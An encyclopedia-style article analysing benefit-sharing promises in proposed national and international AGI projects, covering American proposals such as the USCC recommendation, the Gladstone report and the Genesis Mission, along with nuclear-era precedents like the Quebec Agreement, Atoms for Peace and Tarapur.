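# Benefit-sharing commitments in proposals for national and international AGI projects

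## What an AGI project could share, and with whom

In debates about artificial intelligence, benefit sharing means giving other people or states some of what an AI project yields. It often comes up alongside proposals for a government, an alliance or a treaty body to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as capable as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Backers of such projects usually argue that the technology is too dangerous to spread freely among companies and states. Many of them also promise that allies, poorer countries or their own citizens will share in the results. These positions are in tension, because a government that took control to stop a dangerous technology from spreading will later have the same reason not to spread it, and those who expect a share can foresee this.

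An AGI project is an organised effort to build AGI, run or chartered by one or more governments. Proposals set the threshold for AGI differently. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", a phrase quoted in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) uses "advanced AI" to cover everything from today's largest models up to and including AGI. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until it performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its maker. With hosted access, the model stays on its owner's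 computers, people use it through a website or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another), and the owner can switch it off.

Benefits can also spread without any promise to share them. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish passive distribution through markets from deliberate sharing. Markets have already spread AI widely; by early 2025, users in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 model hundreds of millions of times. A state monopoly would restrict this distribution. Several treaty proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would allow training above a certain amount of computation only inside a single international laboratory, and everyone outside would then depend on what that laboratory chose to share.

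### What there is to share

A model that designs drugs would encode a great deal about how molecules and proteins act on the human body, and the same knowledge could help someone design a pathogen. It is hard to establish how much it would help. Scholefield and colleagues relay an objection by Righetti, who has written on the testing of AI models, that a model able to answer questions about biology cannot necessarily help a non-expert make a weapon. They add that the UK's AI Security Institute has said current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Officials could therefore disagree in good faith about whether to release the model, even with the same test results.

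Dennis and colleagues sort benefits into three kinds: the resources that go into AI (computing power, skilled people, data, knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, and money. They mention a share in governance as a possible fourth. For a state project, it also matters a great deal whether the recipient holds what is shared or only borrows it.

Publishing research is the most familiar form of sharing. If the project released its code, model design and tuning methods, a foreign laboratory with enough chips and engineers could build its own drug model and use it on diseases that the project had neglected. Few countries have the chips or the engineers, so for most of them the papers alone would change little. Publication also can't be reversed, and it could let a capable group rebuild the model without its safeguards or help a rival state catch up. Dennis and colleagues cite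 modelling work in which sharing technology with a lagging state can lead it to join a race that it would otherwise have avoided. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that biological risk may keep AI-run science from being fully open, and that states may come to treat discoveries as strategic assets.

The weights are worth far more to the recipient. A health ministry that held them could run the drug model on its own machines, keep its queries private and retrain the model for local needs. Belfield sketches a scheme in which the project transfers the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each partner state, and they sell access there. He compares it to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations under inspection. The comparison is limited because inspectors can weigh uranium, whereas copying a file leaves the original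 in place. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call the secure transfer of weights an extremely challenging problem. They would consider open publication only once the risks looked low enough, perhaps after better models had overtaken the one in question. A project could cancel a licence but could not be sure that every copy was gone, and anyone who kept one could still remove the drug model's safeguards.

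Hosted access avoids this because the owner can refuse requests that look like pathogen design, limit how far outside developers modify the model, and close an account at once. Researchers abroad can still search for drugs with the model and build products on it if they have reliable internet access, which about a third of the world's people lack. But they cannot count on keeping access to the model. Companies already decide which countries to serve. In January 2025, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country could come to depend on a foreign model for its public services, and the supplier could then threaten to revoke access unless the country adopts some policy. Even without a threat, a sudden withdrawal could leave the country more vulnerable than if it had never accepted the offer.

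The project could also keep the model to itself and share only its outputs, in this case the drugs. A factory anywhere could make a medicine from a published formula, and the formula for one antibiotic reveals little about how to design a pathogen. The project cannot take back a formula once it is shared, but it can stop sharing new ones. Dennis and colleagues regard such narrow applications, in health, farming or public services, as safe enough to begin sharing immediately. The drawback for the recipient is that somebody else chooses which diseases to work on.

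Money is the most flexible benefit, since a government can spend it on hosted access, vaccines or roads. Companies could pledge in advance to share a portion of any profits above a very high threshold, an idea known as the Windfall Clause. Governments could tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets, or a public fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay dividends abroad. Sharing cash from the drug model carries next to no biological risk. But the payments can easily lapse, because legislators must keep approving aid and their voters may have other priorities. In 2023, only five of 31 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income for foreign aid.

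Unlike the other benefits, decision rights let a partner defend the rest. A partner with a veto could block an order cutting its hospitals off from the drug model. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by contribution for an American-led allied project, and thinks each risks either deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects Washington to decide, while notifying and consulting its partners, who could still object or leave. Even a formal vote would have limits under his plan, because the computers would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. For the project, sharing decisions risks delay in an emergency and means more people would know its secrets.

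Sharing the model itself creates a conflict between safety and reliable access, because an owner that can cut off someone using the model to poison people can also cut off an ally. Sharing drugs or money largely avoids this conflict, but gives the recipient no AI capability of its own.

### Partners, non-members and the public

A partner helps to run or fund the project. Belfield has in mind states such as the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. These states have bargaining power. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that advanced chips require, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chips. If they were shut out of an American project, these countries could in principle build their own. Belfield points to a reported European Commission plan for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years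 as a possible core for one. He calls a separate project very much a second-best alternative, partly because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence.

Non-members, the states outside the project, range from poor countries with no AI industry to rivals such as China, and a project would have different reasons for sharing with each. In poor countries, price alone can be an obstacle to access. In January 2025, a year's ChatGPT subscription at 20 dollars a month cost at least a fifth of average yearly income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a dominant United States might offer a rival restricted and conditional sharing to reassure it that its basic economic and security interests would survive. Most non-members have had little part in writing the rules for AI. A United Nations count of seven major AI governance instruments, all negotiated outside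 the UN, found that only the G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none.

The public here means the citizens of the states that fund the project. Belfield expects governments to borrow for such a project, so its cost would remain in the public debt for years. In return, citizens might get hosted access, cheaper medicines, or support if AI takes over their work. Unlike an ally, they cannot withdraw chips or territory. They can vote, but military-grade secrecy would leave them little information for judging the project.

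### Why share at all

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit sharing. Some people want faster growth and development in poorer countries. Others care about technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs, without undue foreign control. Governments at the frontier have the geopolitical aims of winning partners, gaining markets and persuading other states to accept safety rules. Each motive favours a different benefit. Money and medicines help development, while self-determination requires model weights, computing power and trained people. Geopolitical aims favour hosted access to models, because an inducement works best if the giver can withdraw it.

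A state without a frontier model has reason to ignore international limits, since they might hold back its own industry. To induce it to comply, the project would offer it access to the drug model if it accepts inspections and gives up training dangerous systems. The state should agree if that access is worth more to it than a risky programme of its own. Dennis and colleagues add that this works only if the state believes the promise.

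In a note on joint AI projects, Sastry and colleagues distinguish two kinds of justification for sharing benefits. On one view, sharing is owed because everyone bears some of the risk of AI development and humanity as a whole produced the text and images on which developers train their models. On the other, sharing is one side of a deal, as in the Nagoya Protocol, an international agreement that one can crudely read as payment for genetic resources. Belfield adds that careless use of AI in poorer countries could endanger rich ones, which would give the poorer countries some bargaining power, though he leaves open how much.

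Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend the first view in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it. They draw partly on Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which grants everyone a share in scientific advancement and its benefits. They concede that the human-rights argument is strongest where people lack essentials and weakens once those needs are met. They also distinguish the claim to benefit from any right to a say in governance and from measures to control risk. Applied to the drug model, their argument strongly supports a claim on the medicines but gives little support to a claim on the weights.

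If benefit sharing is justified as a right, recipients keep their claim even when they have nothing left to offer, but no court can make a powerful state honour it. Justifying it as a deal gives both sides a reason to keep their commitments for as long as each needs the other.

### The commitment problem

Someone may benefit from making a promise now but have reason to break it later. If others can foresee this, they will not rely on the promise. Social scientists call this a commitment problem, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) defines as the inability to make credible threats or promises.

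Suppose the project is still looking for support. It needs its partners' chips and money, and it wants non-members to hold back from building rival systems, so it promises them all access to the drug model. It does not have to deliver anything yet. Three years later the chips are in place, the partners have paid, and the model proves better at designing pathogens than anyone expected. Every argument for the project is now also an argument for keeping the model inside it. Officials may then invoke the security exception, a rule or power that lets the project's holder withhold promised benefits on grounds of national security or safety. They may be acting in good faith, and because the tests are ambiguous, outsiders could not easily prove them wrong. Partners who expect this will contribute less or keep a project of their own in reserve, and non-members will have less reason not to build rival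 systems.

Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI capabilities matter most strategically, which is when an AGI project would have the most to share. There are already signs of this. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a non-profit, but Dennis and colleagues noted that by early 2025 the press was reporting that the company planned to drop this model to attract investors. The United States, with help from Japan and the Netherlands, applies export controls (legal requirements to obtain a government licence before foreign persons may receive a technology) to advanced AI chips.

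*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines committing to a course of action as making it impossible or costly to go back on. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers an American pledge not to use AI to overpower rivals, and similarly distinguishes costly signals from steps that remove the option of breaking the pledge. For benefit sharing, the surest way to remove that option would be to give partners the model weights in advance, but the case for state control rules this out when the model is dangerous.

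Belfield proposes that partners fund the project in stages, with a new computing cluster every year or two, so that a holder who broke its word would lose the next round of money and chips. This should work while there is a next round, but the deterrent weakens if the holder comes to think that the current model is decisive. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which concerns a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, claims that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs once they believe their survival is at stake. That seems too strong for a promise to share medicines, since no government's survival depends on withholding them. The claim is much harder to dismiss for the weights of the most capable model, where the penalty needed to deter a breach depends on what the holder fears it would lose by sharing.

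## United States plans: the Manhattan Project recommendation and the Genesis Mission

The best-known American proposal for an AGI project promises nothing to allies or the public, so it raises no commitment problem. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress on the security implications of economic relations with China, made the proposal in November 2024. Later American plans offer somewhat more. A 2025 report on a national superintelligence project includes a sentence about sharing with allies, and the Genesis Mission, an AI programme under the Energy Department, has written rules for outside users.

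### The Commission's recommendation

USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins by recommending that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition sets a far higher bar than the first. Many writers would call a system that met it a superintelligence, and a government would have a stronger reason to keep such a system secret than one that matched an ordinary office worker.

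The commissioners name two measures. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress approves much of the federal budget one year at a time, but a large data centre takes years to build and pay for, so a company will want some assurance that the government will still be a customer when it opens.

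The defence secretary would also give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the top priority level in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, and American companies must fill the government's DX orders before any order with a lower rating or none. This measure is the most likely to affect allied customers directly, and it would make them wait longer if the rating covered AI chips. An American chip designer would then have to supply the project before a hospital network in Osaka or a cloud company in Rotterdam.

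The commissioners do not mention allies in the recommendation or say what citizens would receive, and they mention companies only as contractors. Brevity does not fully explain the omission of allies, because the commissioners discuss them elsewhere in the same list. On quantum technology, they want the government to act "unilaterally or with key international partners" and the United States to lead the field along with its allies. They also suggest hearings on a trade coalition of like-minded countries against subsidised Chinese exports. The AGI item belongs to a longer chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Its abstract, key findings and discussion of advanced chips mention allies as partners in export controls or as countries that Beijing accuses of "containment", but do not cover their access to AGI.

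The commissioners also leave open who would own the finished model. If the contractors kept the right to sell it, foreign customers might buy hosted access much as they do now. If the government bought exclusive rights, foreigners would get nothing unless it later decided otherwise.

Congress would have to write any such programme into law and could add terms for allies or the public, so the absence of those terms now is not a refusal. But the two measures would take effect at the start, and any terms of access would come only later, when allies would have less to bargain with.

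The Commission has since given priority to other recommendations. In February 2025, Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, about the AGI plan, when neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI much. By November, the first item in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) was a proposal for a single agency for "economic statecraft", combining the offices that license exports and enforce sanctions. The same proposal came first among the ten priorities that the Indian newspaper The Tribune listed in *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Such an agency would decide which foreigners may have American technology, so it would matter to allies whether or not Congress ever funds an AGI project.

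The Commission has not dropped the idea of AGI altogether, and its March research paper, *Two Loops* (USCC 2026), still uses the 2024 definition. The paper mainly covers China's openly released models, which take less computing power to deploy and so help Chinese manufacturers collect industrial data even when advanced chips are scarce. These models also give other countries an alternative to American ones. A state shut out of an American project could run a Chinese model on its own machines, where neither Washington nor Beijing could easily switch it off. The Commission published its last two annual reports in November, so the 2026 report should come out next month.

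### What supporters expect, and what critics reply

Without a promise of access, other countries could benefit only through American leadership itself. In its chapter on emerging technologies, the USCC argues that the country that leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power and gain economically far into the century. The commissioners warn that Chinese progress could weaken deterrence in the Pacific. They cite a McKinsey estimate that AI could add up to 4.4 trillion dollars a year to the global economy, but the estimate doesn't cover how countries would divide the gain. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

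Someone in Taiwan or Japan could accept this reasoning. If American superiority deters an attack on Taiwan, people there are safer whether or not they ever use the model. Some of the growth would also reach them through trade, even if the United States shared no AI. But allies have no claim to these side effects. The United States could use its lead to win a tariff dispute with Japan without breaking any promise.

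On the day the Commission published its report, the journalist Garrison Lovely described the proposal in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* as a call, based on "threadbare evidence", for a militarised race. He also cited a social media remark that it was telling that the commissioners had not called it an Apollo Project. The choice of model matters for benefit sharing because the United States ran Apollo largely in public, but kept the Manhattan Project secret and stopped sharing its results with its British partners soon after the war.

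The Commission's own chapter gives some support to Lovely's complaint about evidence. The commissioners find that the United States leads in AI models and total computing power, and that China is having "mixed success" across the main parts of the competition. They also document heavy Chinese spending, including more than 150 billion dollars of state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014, and a 2017 strategy to make China a leader in AI by 2030. This is good evidence that China wants to be ahead in AI, but weaker evidence that it is racing to AGI, which the recommendation presupposes.

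Another objection concerns the effect on allies. A commentary from CNAS (2025), a Washington security policy think tank, describes a tension between calling publicly for American "dominance" and wanting allies to build on American technology. It notes that foreign governments were already anxious about depending on American cloud providers. A programme whose stated purpose is to win a race would give them another reason to worry, and they could respond by spending on their own AI systems. Supporters could answer that allies have accepted American dominance in other military technologies for decades. That answer is weaker for AI than for weapons, because allies may well come to run civilian services such as tax offices and schools on American AI.

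### Gladstone AI's superintelligence project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) has the most detail on secrecy and staffing of the American plans. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year working out what a government-backed superintelligence project would need. They interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, laboratory researchers and constitutional lawyers. They define superintelligence as AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. They do not call for a full national project immediately, and they recommend many of their security measures whether or not the government launches one. Most of their sources are anonymous and they redacted some passages, so outsiders cannot check several of their strongest claims, such as their judgement that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly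 penetrated every leading American laboratory.

Harris and Harris argue that superintelligence "must be built by, secured in, and controlled from America". The government would aim to gain and keep a substantial lead over its adversaries, especially China, partly by delaying them, and the project would run offensive operations against rival programmes from the first day. Until researchers know how to control a broad superintelligence, Harris and Harris want the project to favour the narrowest tools that would give the United States a lasting advantage. The first products would therefore probably be tools for holding back other states, which are among the least suitable things to share.

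The security rules would also make it hard to share the model. The project would keep the weights on an isolated network in new facilities far from cities, and the government would screen and monitor the staff. Harris and Harris write that if an adversary stole the weights, an American lead in training the underlying model would vanish at once. A larger stock of chips for running the model might still preserve some advantage. Every allied ministry that held a copy would be another place to steal it from, and most would struggle to meet a standard that a former Mossad operative called "really hard". Belfield's scheme, in which partner states receive the weights through licensed companies or agencies, would have little chance under these rules.

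Foreign staff are a harder problem because many of the world's leading researchers come from abroad and the project could not do without them. Harris and Harris say that a large fraction of researchers at American frontier laboratories are Chinese nationals, whom Beijing can pressure through relatives in China. They want checks on family locations and travel histories, inspections of phones and laptops, and continuous monitoring, and they accept that some of the best people would fail. To recruit more foreign researchers, they propose a faster clearance process and a large expansion of the Limited Access Authorization programme, which helps American national laboratories hire foreigners. These researchers would be employees under American supervision, so their governments would gain no say over the project. An ally might even be worse off if its best scientists left for an American site and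 could not discuss their work when they went home.

The Harrises give their proposed commitment to allies one sentence, near the end of their chapter on the chain of command. They want the United States to commit to "sharing the benefits of superintelligent AI to support our allies", partly to encourage those allies to stay aligned with American security efforts. They do not name the allies, specify the benefits, or say who would decide when an ally had stopped being aligned. The benefit is most naturally read as an inducement, so the United States could withdraw it from an ally that became less aligned. The government could also refuse a loyal ally access to the model without breaking the commitment, by offering medicines or money instead.

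The argument around that sentence is more promising. Harris and Harris expect countries to choose sides in a race, and they think the United States could attract them by publicly committing to democratic oversight of its project, which China could not credibly match. They urge as much transparency as possible, but they also want officials to restrict information about major decisions, and they list freedom-of-information requests among the ways an adversary could learn about a site. Each demand is reasonable by itself, but an ally trying to judge whether the project was keeping its commitments would see only what the security staff released, which is likely to be less than it needs.

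The Harrises' plans also treat allies as suppliers. The Harrises worry that advanced AI chips are largely made and packaged in Taiwan, and that one Taiwanese firm, ASPEED, makes about 70 per cent of a small controller chip used to manage servers. They want American-made alternatives to that controller, but for other components they would accept moving production "to America or our allies". This makes sense for security, since China could sabotage a nearby supplier. It would also weaken the bargaining power of the states most likely to become partners. If the United States could make all the hardware at home, Taiwan would have less to withhold to make it keep a promise.

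Harris and Harris propose an economic "offramp" for Americans, a route by which capabilities developed inside the secure project would eventually reach ordinary citizens and the free market without harming national security. They treat it as necessary in their summary but leave it as an open question for the project's designers in the body of the report. They do not say what tests a capability would have to pass before release, who would run them, or who would settle a dispute over something like the drug-design model.

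Harris and Harris are more definite about investors. Large cloud companies expected to spend about 300 billion dollars on infrastructure in 2025, and Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for the whole project. They suggest that the project could pass profits back to its private investors if it produced a model it could sell securely, and that investors might also get better tax treatment. This would give investors the firmest claim on the project's output, ahead of the taxpayers who would fund its security and oversight. That priority is understandable, because investors can refuse to fund the project and taxpayers mostly cannot. It might also help the public, since investors waiting for a return would press for products to be released. But they would press hardest for products that sell well, which may not be the ones that citizens or poorer countries most need.

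Harris and Harris would offer China and Russia nothing. They report that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation seriously at present, and they point to Russian violations of a 1987 missile treaty and China's refusal to discuss its nuclear build-up. They would consider agreements that did not depend on trust, for example ones enforced with chips that could report tampering and be shut down remotely, but they think such chips are years away. Their position rules out, for now, the restricted sharing with a rival that Dennis and colleagues have suggested as reassurance. But Harris and Harris also expect China to see the project as a threat and try to sabotage it, so there is still a case for some reassurance, which would have to consist of low-risk benefits such as medicines.

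### The Genesis Mission

Harris and Harris concluded that if one department oversaw a national project, it would probably have to be the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and has long experience with supercomputers and nuclear security. Seven months later, President Trump gave that department a different kind of AI programme, a national effort to speed up scientific research with AI, through Executive Order 14363 of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025).

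The Genesis Mission is a plan to use federal scientific datasets to train models for science and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research, according to *Trump Administration launches AI-focused 'Genesis Mission'* from COSSA, an association that represents social scientists. The Energy Department (2025) set the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research. The Mission is not an AGI project, but the executive order establishing it likens it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. Unlike the Commission's recommendation, the order includes written terms for people outside the government.

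The Genesis Mission's platform will bring together the Department of Energy's supercomputers, secure cloud computing, scientific models and data. The order requires the energy secretary to create ways for federal agencies to work with outside partners that have advanced AI, data, computing capacity or scientific expertise. These can include research agreements and partnerships at the department's laboratories. A university or company can therefore gain access by agreement if it has resources useful to the Mission. Members of the public have no general right to use the platform and would benefit only through any discoveries that result.

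The order does not settle who owns those discoveries, but it instructs the secretary to write clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use, including for inventions from AI-directed experiments. Suppose an AI agent on the platform found a new antibiotic using federal data and a private company's model. The government, the company and the laboratory that ran the tests could each claim a share. If the policies allowed the company an exclusive licence, it could set the price, and patients would pay it even though their taxes had funded the data.

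The secretary must set strict and uniform rules for all outside collaborators who use the data, models or computers, and must vet and authorise them to the highest standard. Collaborators must also comply with the laws on classified information, privacy and export control. If the government tightened its export controls, a foreign scientist could therefore lose the use of a model on the platform without anyone amending the order or cancelling an agreement. Such a change can come abruptly, as it did when a June 2026 order cut foreign users off from a frontier model.

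The Genesis Mission order requires the president's science adviser to identify opportunities for international scientific collaboration to support the Mission, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's summary. The adviser must look for opportunities but need not find any, and the clause gives no foreign state a right to use the platform or help direct it. Like other executive orders, this one creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court, and a later president could revoke it.

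Japan is the most important case so far under that clause. It is reportedly providing $500 million of a $1 billion budget, but the size of the payment does not establish what Japan receives in return. Under the order, the energy secretary runs the Mission and the president's science adviser leads it, and foreign contributors have no share in the leadership, however much they pay. Japan's entitlements therefore have to come from separate agreements with the United States. The important terms would cover how much computing time its researchers get, whether its institutes own what they discover, and whether they can keep copies of jointly trained models. Only the right to keep copies would leave Japan with a working system if Washington closed the platform to foreigners.

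An agreement on scientific computing should be easier to keep than promises about AGI. Many of its products would be narrow tools, such as those for designing battery materials or modelling fusion reactors, and would give another state little power to harm the United States. The exception would be models for biology and nuclear science, where the same research can serve weapons. A partner's access might therefore be fairly secure for most of the programme but doubtful for the part its scientists valued most.

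### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Despite its name, it will not function as an AI research laboratory, according to *Who is Jay Clayton?* in the Financial Express. The name follows an executive order of 29 September that directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in much of their official material (STL.News, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy*, 2026).

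Trump assigned the Force to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He added that it would protect the interests of all Americans and improve their lives. The implied benefit is the same as in the Commission's recommendation, growth and security through American leadership, plus a general promise to citizens. The announcement does not mention a state project to build AGI or commit the government to sharing anything with allies or citizens.

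The Force has 120 days to report to the president and his chief of staff, which gives it until early February 2027 if counted from the announcement. The White House released little detail in the first days, but according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of excessive regulation. Members will also look at threats to sectors such as energy, finance and water, and at whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. These topics include neither a state project nor benefit-sharing. The standards could still significantly affect people in other countries if developers had to meet them before offering models abroad.

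The people involved are mostly concerned with security and domestic policy. Clayton's vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and the vice president and the defence secretary are members. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the Force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The list does not include foreign governments. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", which gives him no particular reason to consider what countries trailing the United States should receive.

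Even if the Force recommended sharing, its recommendation would carry limited weight. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. An ally would have reason for the same worry, because the next president could drop a promise that Congress had not voted for.

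## How earlier promises to share atomic energy and GPS were kept

President Roosevelt twice agreed in writing to cooperate with Britain on atomic energy, but Congress had not voted for either agreement. In 1946, within a year of Japan's surrender, Britain lost most of what he had offered. Allies can cite this as a reason to doubt a promise that Congress has not approved. The United States later made promises about civilian nuclear power, reactor fuel for India and satellite navigation. It kept some of them much better than others, and their legal strength explains little of the difference.

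### Britain and the atomic bomb

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943. According to the text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against others or pass on information about it without each other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. American and British scientists working on the same research would have "full and effective interchange of information and ideas". For large plants, which Britain would later most want to copy, the two countries would share information only where it helped to finish the project quickly. Churchill also gave up any claim to postwar industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the president considered fair.

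The two men went further in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, where they agreed in a memorandum that full collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Read literally, this meant that neither government could end the collaboration alone. But hardly anyone knew of the memorandum. After Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, and Churchill had to send them a photograph of it (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*).

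The two governments fell out before Congress acted. In his memorandum *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson, then the State Department's adviser on the subject, traces the dispute to Britain's decision to build its own plutonium reactors. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". The British took this to cover reactor design, but Truman replied that he had understood it to cover only basic science. His officials were also reluctant to help put plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. Clement Attlee, who had succeeded Churchill, argued that Britain was entitled to American help because it had given up its own atomic projects at home during the war, but Britain in effect had to rely on American goodwill to get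 that help.

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, after Congress had spent nearly a year on it, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Section 10 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* prohibited any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards against destructive uses existed. Anyone who disclosed restricted data to give a foreign nation an advantage risked up to twenty years in prison. Section 8 exempted only treaties that the Senate had approved and international agreements that Congress approved after the Act. The Act therefore overrode both of Roosevelt's agreements, which Congress had not approved and did not know about because the administration had not disclosed them.

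Britain recovered a little of the cooperation it had lost because it had uranium the United States needed. From July 1946 the two countries split new uranium ore equally, and British stocks grew far beyond current needs while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in November 1947, and four of its five aims concerned uranium. In January 1948 the governments replaced the Quebec Agreement with a *modus vivendi*, a working arrangement. Under it, the United States got most of the ore, and Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson concedes that in practice the Americans shared less than Britain wanted.

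Congress first loosened the ban on 30 October 1951, when *Public Law 235* allowed the government to give other nations some restricted data, subject to a presidential determination and notice to Congress's joint committee on atomic energy. In 1954 Congress rewrote the Act, keeping the general ban but listing exceptions, according to the text on the legal database Casemine. Close cooperation with Britain on weapons resumed only in 1958, twelve years after the ban and about six years after Britain tested its own bomb. Present law, according to Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 42*, still reserves much of this sharing for allies that make "substantial and material contributions to the mutual defense and security".

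### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Eisenhower made a much broader offer to the United Nations in December 1953, in a speech that became known as Atoms for Peace. Several plans for sharing AI copy its terms. According to *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age* (Nephew and Bowen, 2025), officials thought that nuclear technology would spread whatever the United States did, so they tried to use the offer to attach conditions to that spread.

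Under the bargain, a country that wanted a reactor typically promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. A supplier then sold it the reactor, fuel and training, usually under an agreement between the two governments. Inspectors checked the country's records and measured its nuclear material to make sure that none had gone missing. If the country broke the rules, the supplier could stop deliveries. Most reactors need new fuel regularly, so both sides had a continuing reason to cooperate. If deliveries stopped, the recipient would lose its electricity and the supplier would lose its influence.

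In 1956 governments adopted the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which requires the agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the peaceful contribution of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve military ends. Nephew and Bowen read the early text as heavily favouring use over control. By the 1960s France and China had tested nuclear weapons, and governments wanted stronger controls.

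The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, made the bargain binding. Nuclear-weapon states may not pass on weapons (Article I), other members may not seek them (Article II), and the IAEA inspects the facilities of members without weapons (Article III). Article IV contains the promise of benefits, recognising a right to peaceful nuclear energy and committing members to cooperate in developing it, subject to the treaty's other articles. Article VI commits all members to pursue disarmament. The promise in Article IV is easy to keep because it does not specify how much any state will receive, when, or at what price, so a supplier can turn down a particular sale without clearly breaking it.

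The suppliers broadly kept their promises to share atomic energy. Countries ordered several hundred reactors in the 1960s and 1970s, nuclear power now supplies about a tenth of the world's electricity, and nuclear science has helped fight malaria and malnutrition. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and Nephew and Bowen note that no state has built nuclear weapons while belonging to it. Nuclear power spread less than its supporters had hoped, mostly because reactors were expensive and accidents frightened the public.

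The United States has withheld the technology for enriching uranium and for reprocessing used fuel, either of which can produce bomb material. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not ban these processes. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed ending their transfer to countries that lacked them, but the main supplier states did not agree. The United States then sought similar limits one country at a time. Every American nuclear cooperation agreement signed since 2009 has required more intrusive IAEA inspections, and the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan also gave up enrichment and reprocessing. Many states without nuclear weapons complain that a cartel controls access to a lucrative technology.

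Most buyers have still refused the strictest American terms, in part because Russia and China offer reactors with more generous loans and simpler negotiations. Countries that can buy a comparable reactor from a rival do not depend on American good faith, so this competition may have protected the Atoms for Peace promise better than the wording of Article IV.

### Tarapur

India had no such choice in its bargain over the Tarapur power station, in the west of the country. On 8 August 1963 the United States agreed to sell India "all requirements" of enriched uranium for the station's two American reactors. The agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971), took effect that October and was to last thirty years. India agreed to use the fuel only for peaceful purposes, file monthly reports and admit American inspectors, whose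 role later passed to the IAEA. It could reprocess used fuel only if both governments agreed that the safeguards would still work.

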